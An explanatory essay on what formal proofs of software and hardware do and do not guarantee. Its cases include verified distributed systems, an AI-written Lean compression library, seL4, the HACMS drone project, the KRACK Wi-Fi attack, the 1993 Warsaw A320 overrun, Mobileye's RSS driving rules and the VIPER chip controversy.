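In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in software that runs on several computers at once. They studied three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines and keeps the copies consistent using a protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages.

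The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. In the connecting code, for example, Verdi's server assumed that the operating system would always deliver a client's message in one piece, and crashed when only part of it arrived. One of IronFleet's verification tools misread the prover's output and reported success whenever the prover crashed, even for a program that asserted something false.

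The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified systems' protocols and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs among the 555 bugs in a year's reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much bigger products with far more users. Finding no protocol bugs is still impressive, since such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

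Their explanation is that proof adds a second line of defence. In ordinary code, and in the connecting layer, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. In verified code, a mistake causes a failure only if a fault in the specification or the tools also hides it.

### A compression library proved in Lean

In 2026 the same thing happened with code written by AI. Ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. On slides from June, Lean (2026) describes the AI as having "proved the code correct". The main theorem in the original version was roughly this:

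decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than one gigabyte

The version on the slides lets the caller choose the size limit. The theorem would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged, but other proofs in the lean-zip library cover details of the compression format.

In April, kirancodes had Anthropic's Claude attack lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation in case Claude gave up when it saw that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs, for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, they found four inputs that crashed lean-zip.

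The more serious of the two underlying faults was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program uses. When a program allocates memory for some bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 exceeds that limit, so the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then sets aside only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which can overwrite other data in memory. This is the same kind of overflow as the binary search bug, with larger integers, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

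The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It reads a size from the file and tries to allocate that much memory without checking it, so a file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program crash. The ordinary unzip program first checks the stated size against the file's real size.

Claude found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence for the value of proof than CompCert's. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even without proofs, and Claude itself credited the language's type system. There was also no unverified Lean version of zlib for comparison, and the tools Claude used are much better at catching crashes and memory errors than incorrect output.

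### The probability that a program is perfect

Bugs like these don't make a proof worthless. CompCert's proof removed a kind of bug that every rival compiler still had. Proof also reduces the work of testing, because testers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that focused on the connections between the verified components and everything else, rather than on the components themselves, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

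Both mistakes treat verification as all or nothing. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses an idea of Bev Littlewood's to treat it as a matter of degree. Aviation regulators want the chance of some catastrophic failures to be around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. Realistic random testing can measure failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, but Rushby cites an estimate that a suitable test for the rate regulators want could take 114,000 years. A proof doesn't produce a failure rate, so engineers need some way to connect it to the regulators' number.

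Littlewood suggested estimating the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. One way to picture this probability is as the proportion of programs that would never fail, out of all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job with the same methods.

The probability that the software fails when called on is then:

```
P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)
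```

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. Rushby then makes the very cautious assumption that imperfect software always fails, which leaves a simple upper limit:

```
P(fails) < P(imperfect)
```

This becomes more useful when a system has two channels, such as a complicated autopilot and a much simpler program that watches it for danger. Suppose tests show that the main channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and an assessor who has studied the proof of the simple channel puts the chance that it is imperfect at one in 10,000. The chance that both channels fail on a given demand is then at most:

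10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs in this way, because a situation that makes one program fail is often difficult for the other as well. But whether the second program is perfect doesn't depend on the situation or on what the first program is doing, since it either has a fault somewhere or it doesn't. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the full argument.

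The assessor's figure of one in 10,000 has to cover everything that could make the proof misleading. From personal experience, Rushby worries most about wrongly formalised specifications and assumptions, and next about parts of the system that the analysis missed. Rushby is much less worried about faults in the prover, and allows only about one in 100,000 for them because no false result from a major prover was known to have reached wider use.

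Two Lean bugs reported in 2026 make that last allowance look less safe. In July, a bug led Lean's proof checker to accept a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that somebody had produced using AI. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug making a tiny bogus proof appear valid. Rushby's advice to use several different checkers is a sensible defence, and Lean already has independent ones.

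The more serious weakness is that the probability of imperfection is a judgement rather than a measurement. Rushby's definition of perfection includes having the right requirements, but the calculation leaves out mistakes in the requirements, on the grounds that they would undermine the safety case for the whole system. Rushby also says that such mistakes seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. So the 10⁻⁸ holds only if the requirements are right. An assessor's opinions of the two channels may also be connected, in which case multiplying the two probabilities is no longer justified. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue to work on that problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, using a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

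Even as a rough guide, Rushby's approach answers Fetzer better than the angry letters did. Rushby accepts nearly all of Fetzer's worries as real hazards and proposes reducing them until the remaining risk is acceptable for the particular system. The approach also suggests that a bug in a verified program shows only that this program was imperfect, and that how much it should lower confidence in other programs depends on where the bug was. The overflow in Lean's runtime was a reason to worry about every program written in Lean, whereas the crash in lean-zip's archive reader was mainly a reason to verify the archive reader.

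## Does a proof make a system secure or safe?

Rushby's calculation treats failures as accidents. If a program goes wrong on one input in a billion, ordinary users will rarely encounter the fault, but an attacker who knows about it will send that input every time. Attackers can also do things that the program's specification doesn't mention, such as timing the program or breaking into another program on the same machine. "Secure" is therefore a stronger claim than "correct". "Safe" is a different claim, because it concerns harm to people, which can happen even when every program involved is correct and secure.

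### A correct program that gives away a password

Suppose a program compares a guess with a stored password of eight lower-case letters. Its specification requires it to answer "yes" exactly when they match. The obvious implementation compares them letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It gives the right answer to every guess, and a proof of its functional correctness would be short.

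But the program takes slightly longer for each letter that matches. An attacker who can time it precisely can try all 26 possibilities for the first letter, keep the one with the slowest answer, and move on to the second. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter passwords, but this attack needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. The proof is still valid, but its model of the program doesn't include running time, so the specification can't rule out leaking the password through timing.

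The author could add a clock to the model, but attackers may then find something else it leaves out. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) gives an example based on the Spectre attack, disclosed in January 2018. A line of C reads item i of a list only if i is within the list's length. To save time, a modern processor guesses the result of that test and starts reading before the test finishes. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the item, but the read has already changed the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. An attacker can detect the change by timing. Someone using a model that left out this guessing could prove that the line never disturbs the rest of the cache, but the proof would be no use on a real chip.

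Murray and van Oorschot point out that "secure" can mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually make on it over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks by somebody with stated powers of observation and computation. A proof can establish only the last of these, and only for a model of the system. They suspect that most people who hear "proved secure" take it to mean that the system withstands all possible attacks.

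Their evidence is a Google search from February 2018, which found over 8,300 pages that mentioned the seL4 microkernel alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "zero bugs". This measure is crude, since it also counts pages that deny the claim. The developers' own university also exaggerated, announcing in 2009 that they had proved the kernel "100 per cent bug-free" and therefore immune to crashes, according to a press release quoted on the Secure Coding mailing list.

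### What the seL4 theorems cover

A microkernel controls which programs can use which parts of memory and which can send messages to each other. If it does this properly, an attacker who takes over one program can't reach the rest. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of verified C code, and several separate theorems apply to it.

The functional correctness theorem, proved in 2009, is that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. For some processors, the developers have extended this to the machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The theorem rules out many of the mistakes that attackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, but it does not by itself guarantee that programs are isolated from one another. If the specification had allowed every program to read every other program's memory, the code could still have been proved correct.

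The developers therefore also proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, and these theorems carry over to the code. Integrity means that a program can't change data unless the system's access policy lets it. For example, if the policy allows program A only to send messages to program B, then A can alter only itself, B's message buffer and the record of whether B is running or waiting. Confidentiality means that a program can't learn anything about another without permission. The confidentiality proof needs a stricter set-up. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), it relies on a scheduler that gives each group of programs a fixed slice of time in a fixed rotation.

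The developers are unusually open about what they assume. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code in the Arm version, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the handling of caches. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that any devices able to write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved. A faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel.

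The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers comment, "We know this not to be the case." Their proof covers information that programs might pass through the kernel's stored data, but not through timing.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. They are reporting on their own product, but the code and proofs are public, and Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in other people's systems.

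### Timing channels in 2026

Two programs that share a cache can illustrate the timing problem. One, the Trojan, can read a secret but isn't allowed to send messages. The other, the spy, can communicate with the outside world. To send a 1, the Trojan reads a lot of memory, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing. The spy times its own reads, and slow reads mean 1. The Trojan passes on the secret without writing to any memory that the spy can read, so the kernel's access rules don't block the transfer.

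The remedy is called time protection. The operating system gives each program its own part of the larger caches. When it switches between programs, it clears the smaller caches and other hidden records inside the processor, then waits so that every switch takes the same time. The research group behind seL4 has built this and found it effective where the hardware allows it. But Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* reports that complete protection is impossible on present hardware, which doesn't give the operating system all the controls it needs. The group's partners at ETH Zurich have added a suitable instruction, fence.t, to an experimental processor.

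The proof is unfinished. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) explains that the team originally changed the kernel's specification to record every memory address the kernel touches. This broke many existing proofs because they relied on certain operations changing nothing, and those operations now changed the record. More than 685 breakages remained even after some repairs. The team now plans to show that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses, which avoids most of the breakage. It is still working on this for the abstract specification, and the C code comes next.

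Even the finished proof will depend on the chip. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), the proof relies entirely on a new "hardware–software contract", a set of guarantees about which hidden records the operating system can divide up or clear. The theorem will not cover a processor that does not meet those guarantees.

### How a drone became unhackable

seL4 is also behind the most famous claim that proof can defeat hackers. DARPA, the American military research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Each aircraft had a flight computer, which controlled the motors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer and used it to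 separate the critical software from the camera software, which they left on ordinary Linux.

A "Red Team" of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft before the work began and after each stage. They got into the original helicopter within an hour. Fisher, who founded the programme, writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the testers had the source code and documentation and took part in design meetings. In the later tests they also had full control of the camera's part of the system and could run any code they liked there. They never managed to disrupt the rebuilt aircraft. The HACMS team was confident enough to repeat the attacks in February 2017 during a flight with a safety pilot on board.

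Journalists simplified this. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) describes key parts of the helicopter as "unhackable with existing technology", although it also quotes Jeannette Wing of Microsoft Research calling it "ridiculous" to claim that a whole system is proved correct. Fox News' *DARPA unveils hack proof drone* quotes Fisher as saying that the software was proved invulnerable "to large classes of attack", then in the next sentence calls the drone "invulnerable to cyber attack". The people selling the technology simplified it too. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* describes the company's own flight controller as "hack-proof".

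The engineers had listed the attacks they were not trying to stop. This table combines the tests and exclusions in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) with the assumptions in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 developers.

| Attack | What the project did about it |
|---|---|
| Malicious camera software tries to change the helicopter's route | Tested in flight, and the attack failed |
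| An infected device in the USB socket tries to spread a virus | Tested in flight, and the attack failed |
| Jamming the radio | Excluded, though the aircraft should switch to a planned response when it loses contact |
| Flooding the receiver with messages | Excluded |
| Guessing the encryption key, or exploiting a fault in the encryption code | Assumed impossible in the quadcopter's security analysis |
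| Stealing an authorised operator's identity | No defence, because the aircraft obeys every authorised command |

The last row includes commands to crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues sensibly allowed these, because a military commander may need to destroy a drone and the software can't judge whether the order is legitimate. But a thief with the right credentials could then crash a "hacker-proof" helicopter, and every theorem would still hold. The assumption about encryption could also fail, because even verified cryptographic libraries have had bugs.

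The proofs also covered less of the aircraft than the headlines suggested. The seL4 developers write that their tools do not yet prove the security of the whole system, and that they connect their theorems to the security analysis of the whole aircraft only informally. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's. The team accepted this because the mission computer separated the flight computer from the outside world.

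In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack". The team found no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in any of the verified components it examined. That is an excellent result against attackers who knew the design and started from inside. We can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from proof, because the engineers also divided the software into partitions and rewrote much of it in a safer programming language. Good partitions would have helped even without a proof, but the proof added a strong reason to believe they would hold against attacks nobody had tried.

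### Wi-Fi and the missing theorem

The HACMS engineers knew which arguments they had left informal. The designers of Wi-Fi security had proofs for two important parts of their system, but for over a decade nobody noticed that the parts were not secure when combined.

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. Researchers at Stanford proved this "four-way handshake" secure in 2005. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the KRACK attack, which let someone within radio range decrypt traffic on networks using WPA2, then the standard protection. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post, asked how this could happen to a protocol formally proved secure.

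When the phone receives the third message of the handshake, it installs the new key and replies with the fourth message. If that reply is lost, the access point resends the third message, and a vulnerable phone installs the same key again. Installing a key also resets the counter that numbers the phone's packets, so an attacker can force a reset by blocking the reply.

The counter matters because the phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits, the keystream, which it calculates from the key and the packet's number. If two packets have the same key and number, they have the same keystream. Write P₁ and P₂ for the original packets, C₁ and C₂ for the encrypted ones, S for the keystream, and ⊕ for the operation that combines two strings bit by bit and cancels out when repeated:

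```
C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S
C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S
C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂
```

The last line no longer contains the keystream, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out the other. Guessing is often easy because so much network traffic is predictable.

The attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side, so the properties proved of the handshake still hold. A separate proof showed that the encryption was secure, assuming that no packet number is ever used twice with the same key. But no theorem showed that the handshake never makes a phone break this assumption. The handshake proof did not consider when a phone installs the key, or how often.

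The repair was to stop phones from reinstalling a key already in use. Researchers later built a single model of both the handshake and the encryption, used an automatic prover to find the KRACK attacks in it, and proved that certain repairs block them. Formal methods could therefore find the flaw, but somebody had to think of modeling the two parts together, and that happened only after the attack. A proof about the protocol also doesn't show that every phone follows it. Version 2.6 of wpa_supplicant, a widely used Wi-Fi program, was still vulnerable after an attempted fix because its code was more complicated than the model.

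### Why safety belongs to the whole system

WPA2 combined two secure parts into an insecure system, and parts can combine to cause physical harm in much the same way. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents involving software, built *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) around the argument that safety is an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to a system as a whole and can't be found by examining its parts separately. Her example is a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can find out how reliably the valve opens, but whether it is safe depends on what flows through it, what it connects to and when the operators open it.

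Reliability and safety are therefore different properties. A component that does exactly what its designers specified can still contribute to a disaster, and one that fails may hurt nobody if the rest of the system compensates. Leveson holds that most accidents involving software come from wrong requirements rather than from code that departs from them. If so, proving that code meets its requirements does not address the cause of most of these accidents. Rushby, who works on formal proofs, said much the same about safety-critical systems.

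Leveson counts the people and organisations around a machine as part of the system. Operators, managers, maintenance staff and regulators help keep the machine within safe limits, and their behaviour changes over the years. For instance, pressure to save money may lead to longer gaps between inspections without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

Leveson objects to starting with a component, proving something about it and calling the result safe, but she doesn't object to formal methods themselves. She led a team that wrote a formal specification for TCAS II, which warns pilots of possible collisions. Her approach is to start from the harm that people want to prevent, work out what each part of the system must and must not do, and only then check the parts. A proof can be very useful for that last step.

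### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 in Warsaw shows how reasonable rules for a component can go wrong. The plane was an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board. The tower had warned the crew about wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual and tilted the aircraft slightly to counter an expected crosswind. But the wind had shifted and was now partly behind them. It was also raining heavily, and there was water on the runway.

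After landing, a pilot slows an airliner with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Using the spoilers or reverse thrust in the air can be catastrophic, so the A320's designers had the computers block both until the aircraft was on the ground. In 1991, a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser deployed in flight, killing all 223 people on board.

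The computers could not directly detect whether the plane was on the ground, so they relied on indirect signs. Reverse thrust required enough weight on both main landing legs to compress their shock absorbers. The ground spoilers required either that compression or wheels turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. The wheel brakes also depended on the wheels turning fast enough.

According to the Polish accident report, the right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the right wheels were sliding on the water instead of spinning up, so neither condition for the spoilers held. The spoilers and reversers started working only after the left leg came down, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

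In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the braking systems should be available whenever the aircraft was on the runway, and never in the air. The specification was the rule about weight and wheel speed. The domain assumption connecting them was that an aircraft on the runway soon has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels. This is true of nearly every landing, but it was false for nine seconds in Warsaw. The software behaved as specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded without changing the outcome.

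The investigators named the crew's decisions after the wind shear warning as the cause of the crash. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the manual didn't give enough information about how much extra runway a faster landing needs. These findings fit Leveson's view better than the popular account, in which a computer caused the crash, because the warning, the manual, the weather and the braking rules each made some sense separately.

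It also shows why "safe" is hard to write down as a single property. The rule about both legs protected against reverse thrust in the air. Making the rule stricter improves that protection but also makes it more likely that the brakes will be unavailable after the aircraft has landed. Airbus later reduced the weight required on each leg, which shifted the balance between the two dangers. A proof can show that the software follows whatever rule the designers choose, but they need evidence about how aircraft actually land to choose it.

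### A formula for safe driving

Car makers face the same difficulty because much of the danger on roads comes from other drivers. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Intel, which had just bought Mobileye, promoted the idea under the headline "A Plan to Develop Safe Autonomous Vehicles. And Prove It."

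RSS uses a proof because testing would take too long. Engineers would need roughly 30 billion miles of driving data to show that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, and they might have to start again after every change to the software. RSS turns ordinary ideas of careful driving into mathematical rules, including not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where the view is limited.

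The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car spends its response time accelerating, and then brakes only as hard as the rules oblige it to. The safe distance is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

```
d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking it will apply afterwards, and b_f is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

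Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it starts to brake, reaching 31.5 m/s, and needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 83 metres.

If the rear car has worn tyres or reaches an icy stretch, and can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 125 metres. If it has kept only the 83 metres that the formula gave for good braking, it will hit the stationary car in front at about 57 km/h. The algebra is correct, but the braking rate used in it was false.

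### Safe, or not to blame?

Even if all the numbers are right, the main RSS theorem does not rule out crashes. The RSS paper acknowledges that no car can guarantee it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others close on every side, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. The paper therefore defines when a car is to blame for a crash, and proves that a car that always follows the rules is never to blame.

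For two cars in one lane, the argument is roughly as follows. The rear car may drive normally until the gap falls below d, and must then begin braking at b_r or harder within time t. By the calculation above, it will stop in time as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_f. So if the cars collide, either the rear car broke the rule or something happened for which it is not responsible under the rule, such as another car cutting into the gap. If every road user followed the rules and all the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

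A self-driving car that is hit from behind by a lorry while waiting at a red light is blameless under RSS, but its passengers may still be killed. A company's cars could even have a poor injury record without ever being to blame, if they braked in ways that the human drivers behind them found hard to anticipate. Mobileye's researchers partly dealt with this by adding a rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Intel used the word "safe" in its headline, but being safe is still different from never being to blame.

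The theorem also assumes that the car has accurate positions and speeds for everything around it. Mobileye treats perception errors as a separate problem, which it addresses with statistical testing and more than one sensing system. Neural networks do much of the perception, and guarantees for them are a separate subject.

The most detailed criticism of the following-distance rule came from Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They accept the physics but question how a car would get the numbers the rule needs. A car's braking depends on its tyres, brakes and load, and on the slope, curve and surface of the road. Some of these can change while the car is braking, for example when the front car stops on dry tarmac and the one behind slides over ice. The rear car also has to allow for how well the front car can brake, which it can't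 measure.

Choosing the worst plausible value for every parameter might make the car impractical to drive. At 30 m/s, a gap of 125 metres takes more than four seconds to cover, while drivers commonly learn to leave two. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to keep dropping back. More optimistic values make the car usable, but the proof then doesn't apply on the days when the road is most dangerous.

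Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula itself misses some collisions. It compares where the two cars stop, which is enough if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one. If the rear car brakes harder, the two can collide before they stop. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before its stronger brakes take effect, so it would hit the front car if the gap were smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

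Mobileye had already answered the question about numbers in the 2017 paper by proposing that regulators set the values in the RSS formula. The values can differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and wet roads. Weast worked on RSS for Intel, so the 2019 paper was partly an attempt by RSS supporters to repair it. Weast also chaired the group behind IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that lists the assumptions about other road users that a model like RSS must consider, but does not fix the values.

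This answer is reasonable, and it is better than leaving the numbers hidden in a company's software, because the public can argue about how much risk a following distance should allow. But it makes the guarantee depend on a political decision as well as on physics. It also requires the car to know which values apply. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own values and its own proof. A car could then keep a long distance on a snowy hill without having to do so everywhere. The proof for snow applies only once the car has recognised the snow, and they treat that recognition as a matter of probability.

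## What happened when products were sold as proved?

Mobileye published its formula for following distance, so anyone can dispute the numbers that go into it. The buyer of a finished product usually sees only a sentence or two about the proof and has to trust whoever wrote them. Such descriptions led to two well-documented disputes, one over a British microprocessor in the late 1980s and one over cryptographic software in 2026.

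### A chip for systems that must not fail

VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) came from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence research station. Its designers, John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw, meant it for aircraft, nuclear power stations and other places where a computer fault can kill. They kept it very simple, with few instructions and no interrupts (signals that let outside devices break into a running program). It stopped whenever it encountered an illegal instruction, an unexpected arithmetic overflow or a memory that failed to respond.

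Around the start of 1988, the Ministry licensed Charter Technologies, a company in Worcester, to develop and sell software for the chip. Charter had claimed in a December 1987 brochure that no earlier commercial microprocessor had come with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". The same claim appeared on the registration form for a September 1988 symposium at RSRE. RSRE's director, Nigel Hughes, spoke of "a proven correct design", according to an article in The Independent reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991).

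RSRE had hired Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to do the most demanding part of the proof. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn quoted the brochure as an example of how people can lose sight of a proof's limits. Cohn also quoted an article by an engineer at Cambridge Consultants, which said that the design had been proved all the way down to the logic gates. Cohn noted that nobody had done any formal proof at or near that level.

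### Four descriptions of VIPER

The designers planned to prove VIPER correct in stages, using four descriptions of it:

- The top level is a single function, called NEXT. It takes the contents of the memory and of the registers that a programmer can see, and returns their contents after one instruction.
- The major-state level divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it, reading from memory and doing arithmetic.
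- The block level describes the main units of the chip, including the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and what passes between them at each tick of the clock.
- The gate level is the circuit itself, as the manufacturers designed it.

If each description provably agreed with the one above it, the circuit would agree with NEXT. NASA commissioned two Texas researchers, Brock and Hunt, to check whether each one did. Their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) goes through the links between descriptions one at a time.

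| Link | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | Cullyer's proof by hand, then Cohn's in the HOL proof assistant | Cohn found errors in Cullyer's model, which invalidated the hand proof, and completed a proof for a corrected model |
| Major state to block | None | Cohn abandoned this link and tried to connect the block level directly to the top |
| Top level to block | Cohn, in HOL | Unfinished |
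| Block to gate | Simulation at RSRE | Extensive, with no proof that it covered every case |

The only completed proof therefore linked the top level to a description that had no proved connection to the circuit. Cullyer's errors show how loose that connection was. In his major-state model, the chip checked the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. The real chips did not have this fault, because nobody had built them from that model. Cohn took this as a reason to ask how much extra security verification really provided at the time, since correcting a model doesn't improve the chip if the model's mistakes never reach it.

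### What the completed proof left out

Cohn's major-state proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps of logic. It showed that VIPER goes through the right phases for each type of instruction, but not that its arithmetic is correct. The two descriptions of VIPER that the proof compared used the same formula for the work of the ALU, so HOL only had to match the formulas, without evaluating them. If that formula had made 2 + 2 equal 5, the same proof would still have succeeded. Cohn wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" based on this proof alone.

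The top-level specification also had no way to describe signals from outside, such as an operator resetting the chip, or to cover what happens when the memory takes too long to reply. Stopping safely after a memory failure was one of the main reasons for trusting VIPER with people's lives, but no proof against this specification could show that the chip would do so. According to Brock and Hunt, RSRE knew about the omission, but its scientists did not feel ready to attempt the more complicated kind of specification needed.

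Brock and Hunt also found a gap in the arithmetic. NEXT defines addition as an operation on 32-bit strings, but nothing in the formal work connects that operation with adding two whole numbers or defines what the overflow signal means. A programmer would therefore have had no basis for proving that a VIPER program added two signed numbers correctly. Hunt's own microprocessor, the FM8502, did have theorems making this connection.

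### The block level

The block-level work was more useful because, unlike the earlier work, it included the ALU's calculations, but it was also much harder. RSRE supplied part of the description as drawings, which Cohn had to translate into logic, sometimes using the names on the lines to guess which ones connected. In the first attempt, Cohn swapped two of the names. The faulty version still produced plausible results, and Cohn noticed the mistake only later, while looking through the description unsystematically.

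Cohn then worked out, in several million steps, what the block model does for every type of instruction. The remaining task was to show that these results agree with NEXT. For an addition, NEXT lengthens both numbers to 33 bits, adds them to get 34 bits and keeps the last 32. The block model adds the two 32-bit numbers directly, gets 33 bits and keeps the last 32. Brock and Hunt thought it fairly obvious that the answers are the same. But HOL had no library of facts about bit strings to prove it from, and other cases were much less obvious.

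The project had limited money, and Cohn stopped there. Cohn gave the unfinished results to the designers, who read through them and saw nothing wrong. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (May 1988), Cohn described the proof as "partially completed" and warned against careless use of the word "verification".

The proofs came too late for the first chips. Manufacturers were already building them when Cambridge began work on the major-state model. The chips were finished, and advertisements had appeared, before Cambridge started on the block level.

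In response, Cohn proposed that anyone who calls a device "verified" should name the level of description that the proof reached, such as "verified at the major-state level", and list the features it left out and the conditions it assumed. The conditions are easy to lose because an advertisement can omit them, whereas a formal theorem has to include them as the "if" in front of its conclusion. Cohn's analysis of the block model assumed, for instance, that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction.

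### Simulating the gates

RSRE checked the gates by a method it called intelligent exhaustion, which takes advantage of inputs that don't affect the output. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test covers two cases. In a larger circuit, an engineer can mark many inputs as "don't care" and cover a huge number of cases with a manageable number of tests. If the tests cover every case, the result is as good as a proof.

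The engineers ran more than 6,000 of these tests and found errors in the early designs that ordinary simulation would probably have missed. But they never proved that the tests covered everything. Adders were particularly hard to test because almost every digit can affect the final carry. Checking the carry takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² tests for numbers of n bits, which is 64 for 4 bits but about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore split the ALU into eight 4-bit slices, tested each one separately, and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices would work together.

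So no stage fully checked VIPER's arithmetic. The major-state proof never evaluated it, Cohn's block-level proof stopped before reaching it, and the simulations covered it only in slices. There is no sign that VIPER added wrongly, but a buyer who read about "a proof that the chip conforms" would surely have assumed that the proof covered addition.

### The verdict, and two kinds of concession

Brock and Hunt interviewed the designers in April 1989 and concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified." They accepted that engineers had simulated and checked it very thoroughly, and they admired the attempt. They were not entirely disinterested, since Hunt had a rival chip that their report often praises. However, the main facts came from Cohn and RSRE, and Cullyer had indicated on a draft that he agreed with the conclusions. This comes from a July 1990 Computer Weekly article, forwarded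 to HOL users by Windley (1990) in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*.

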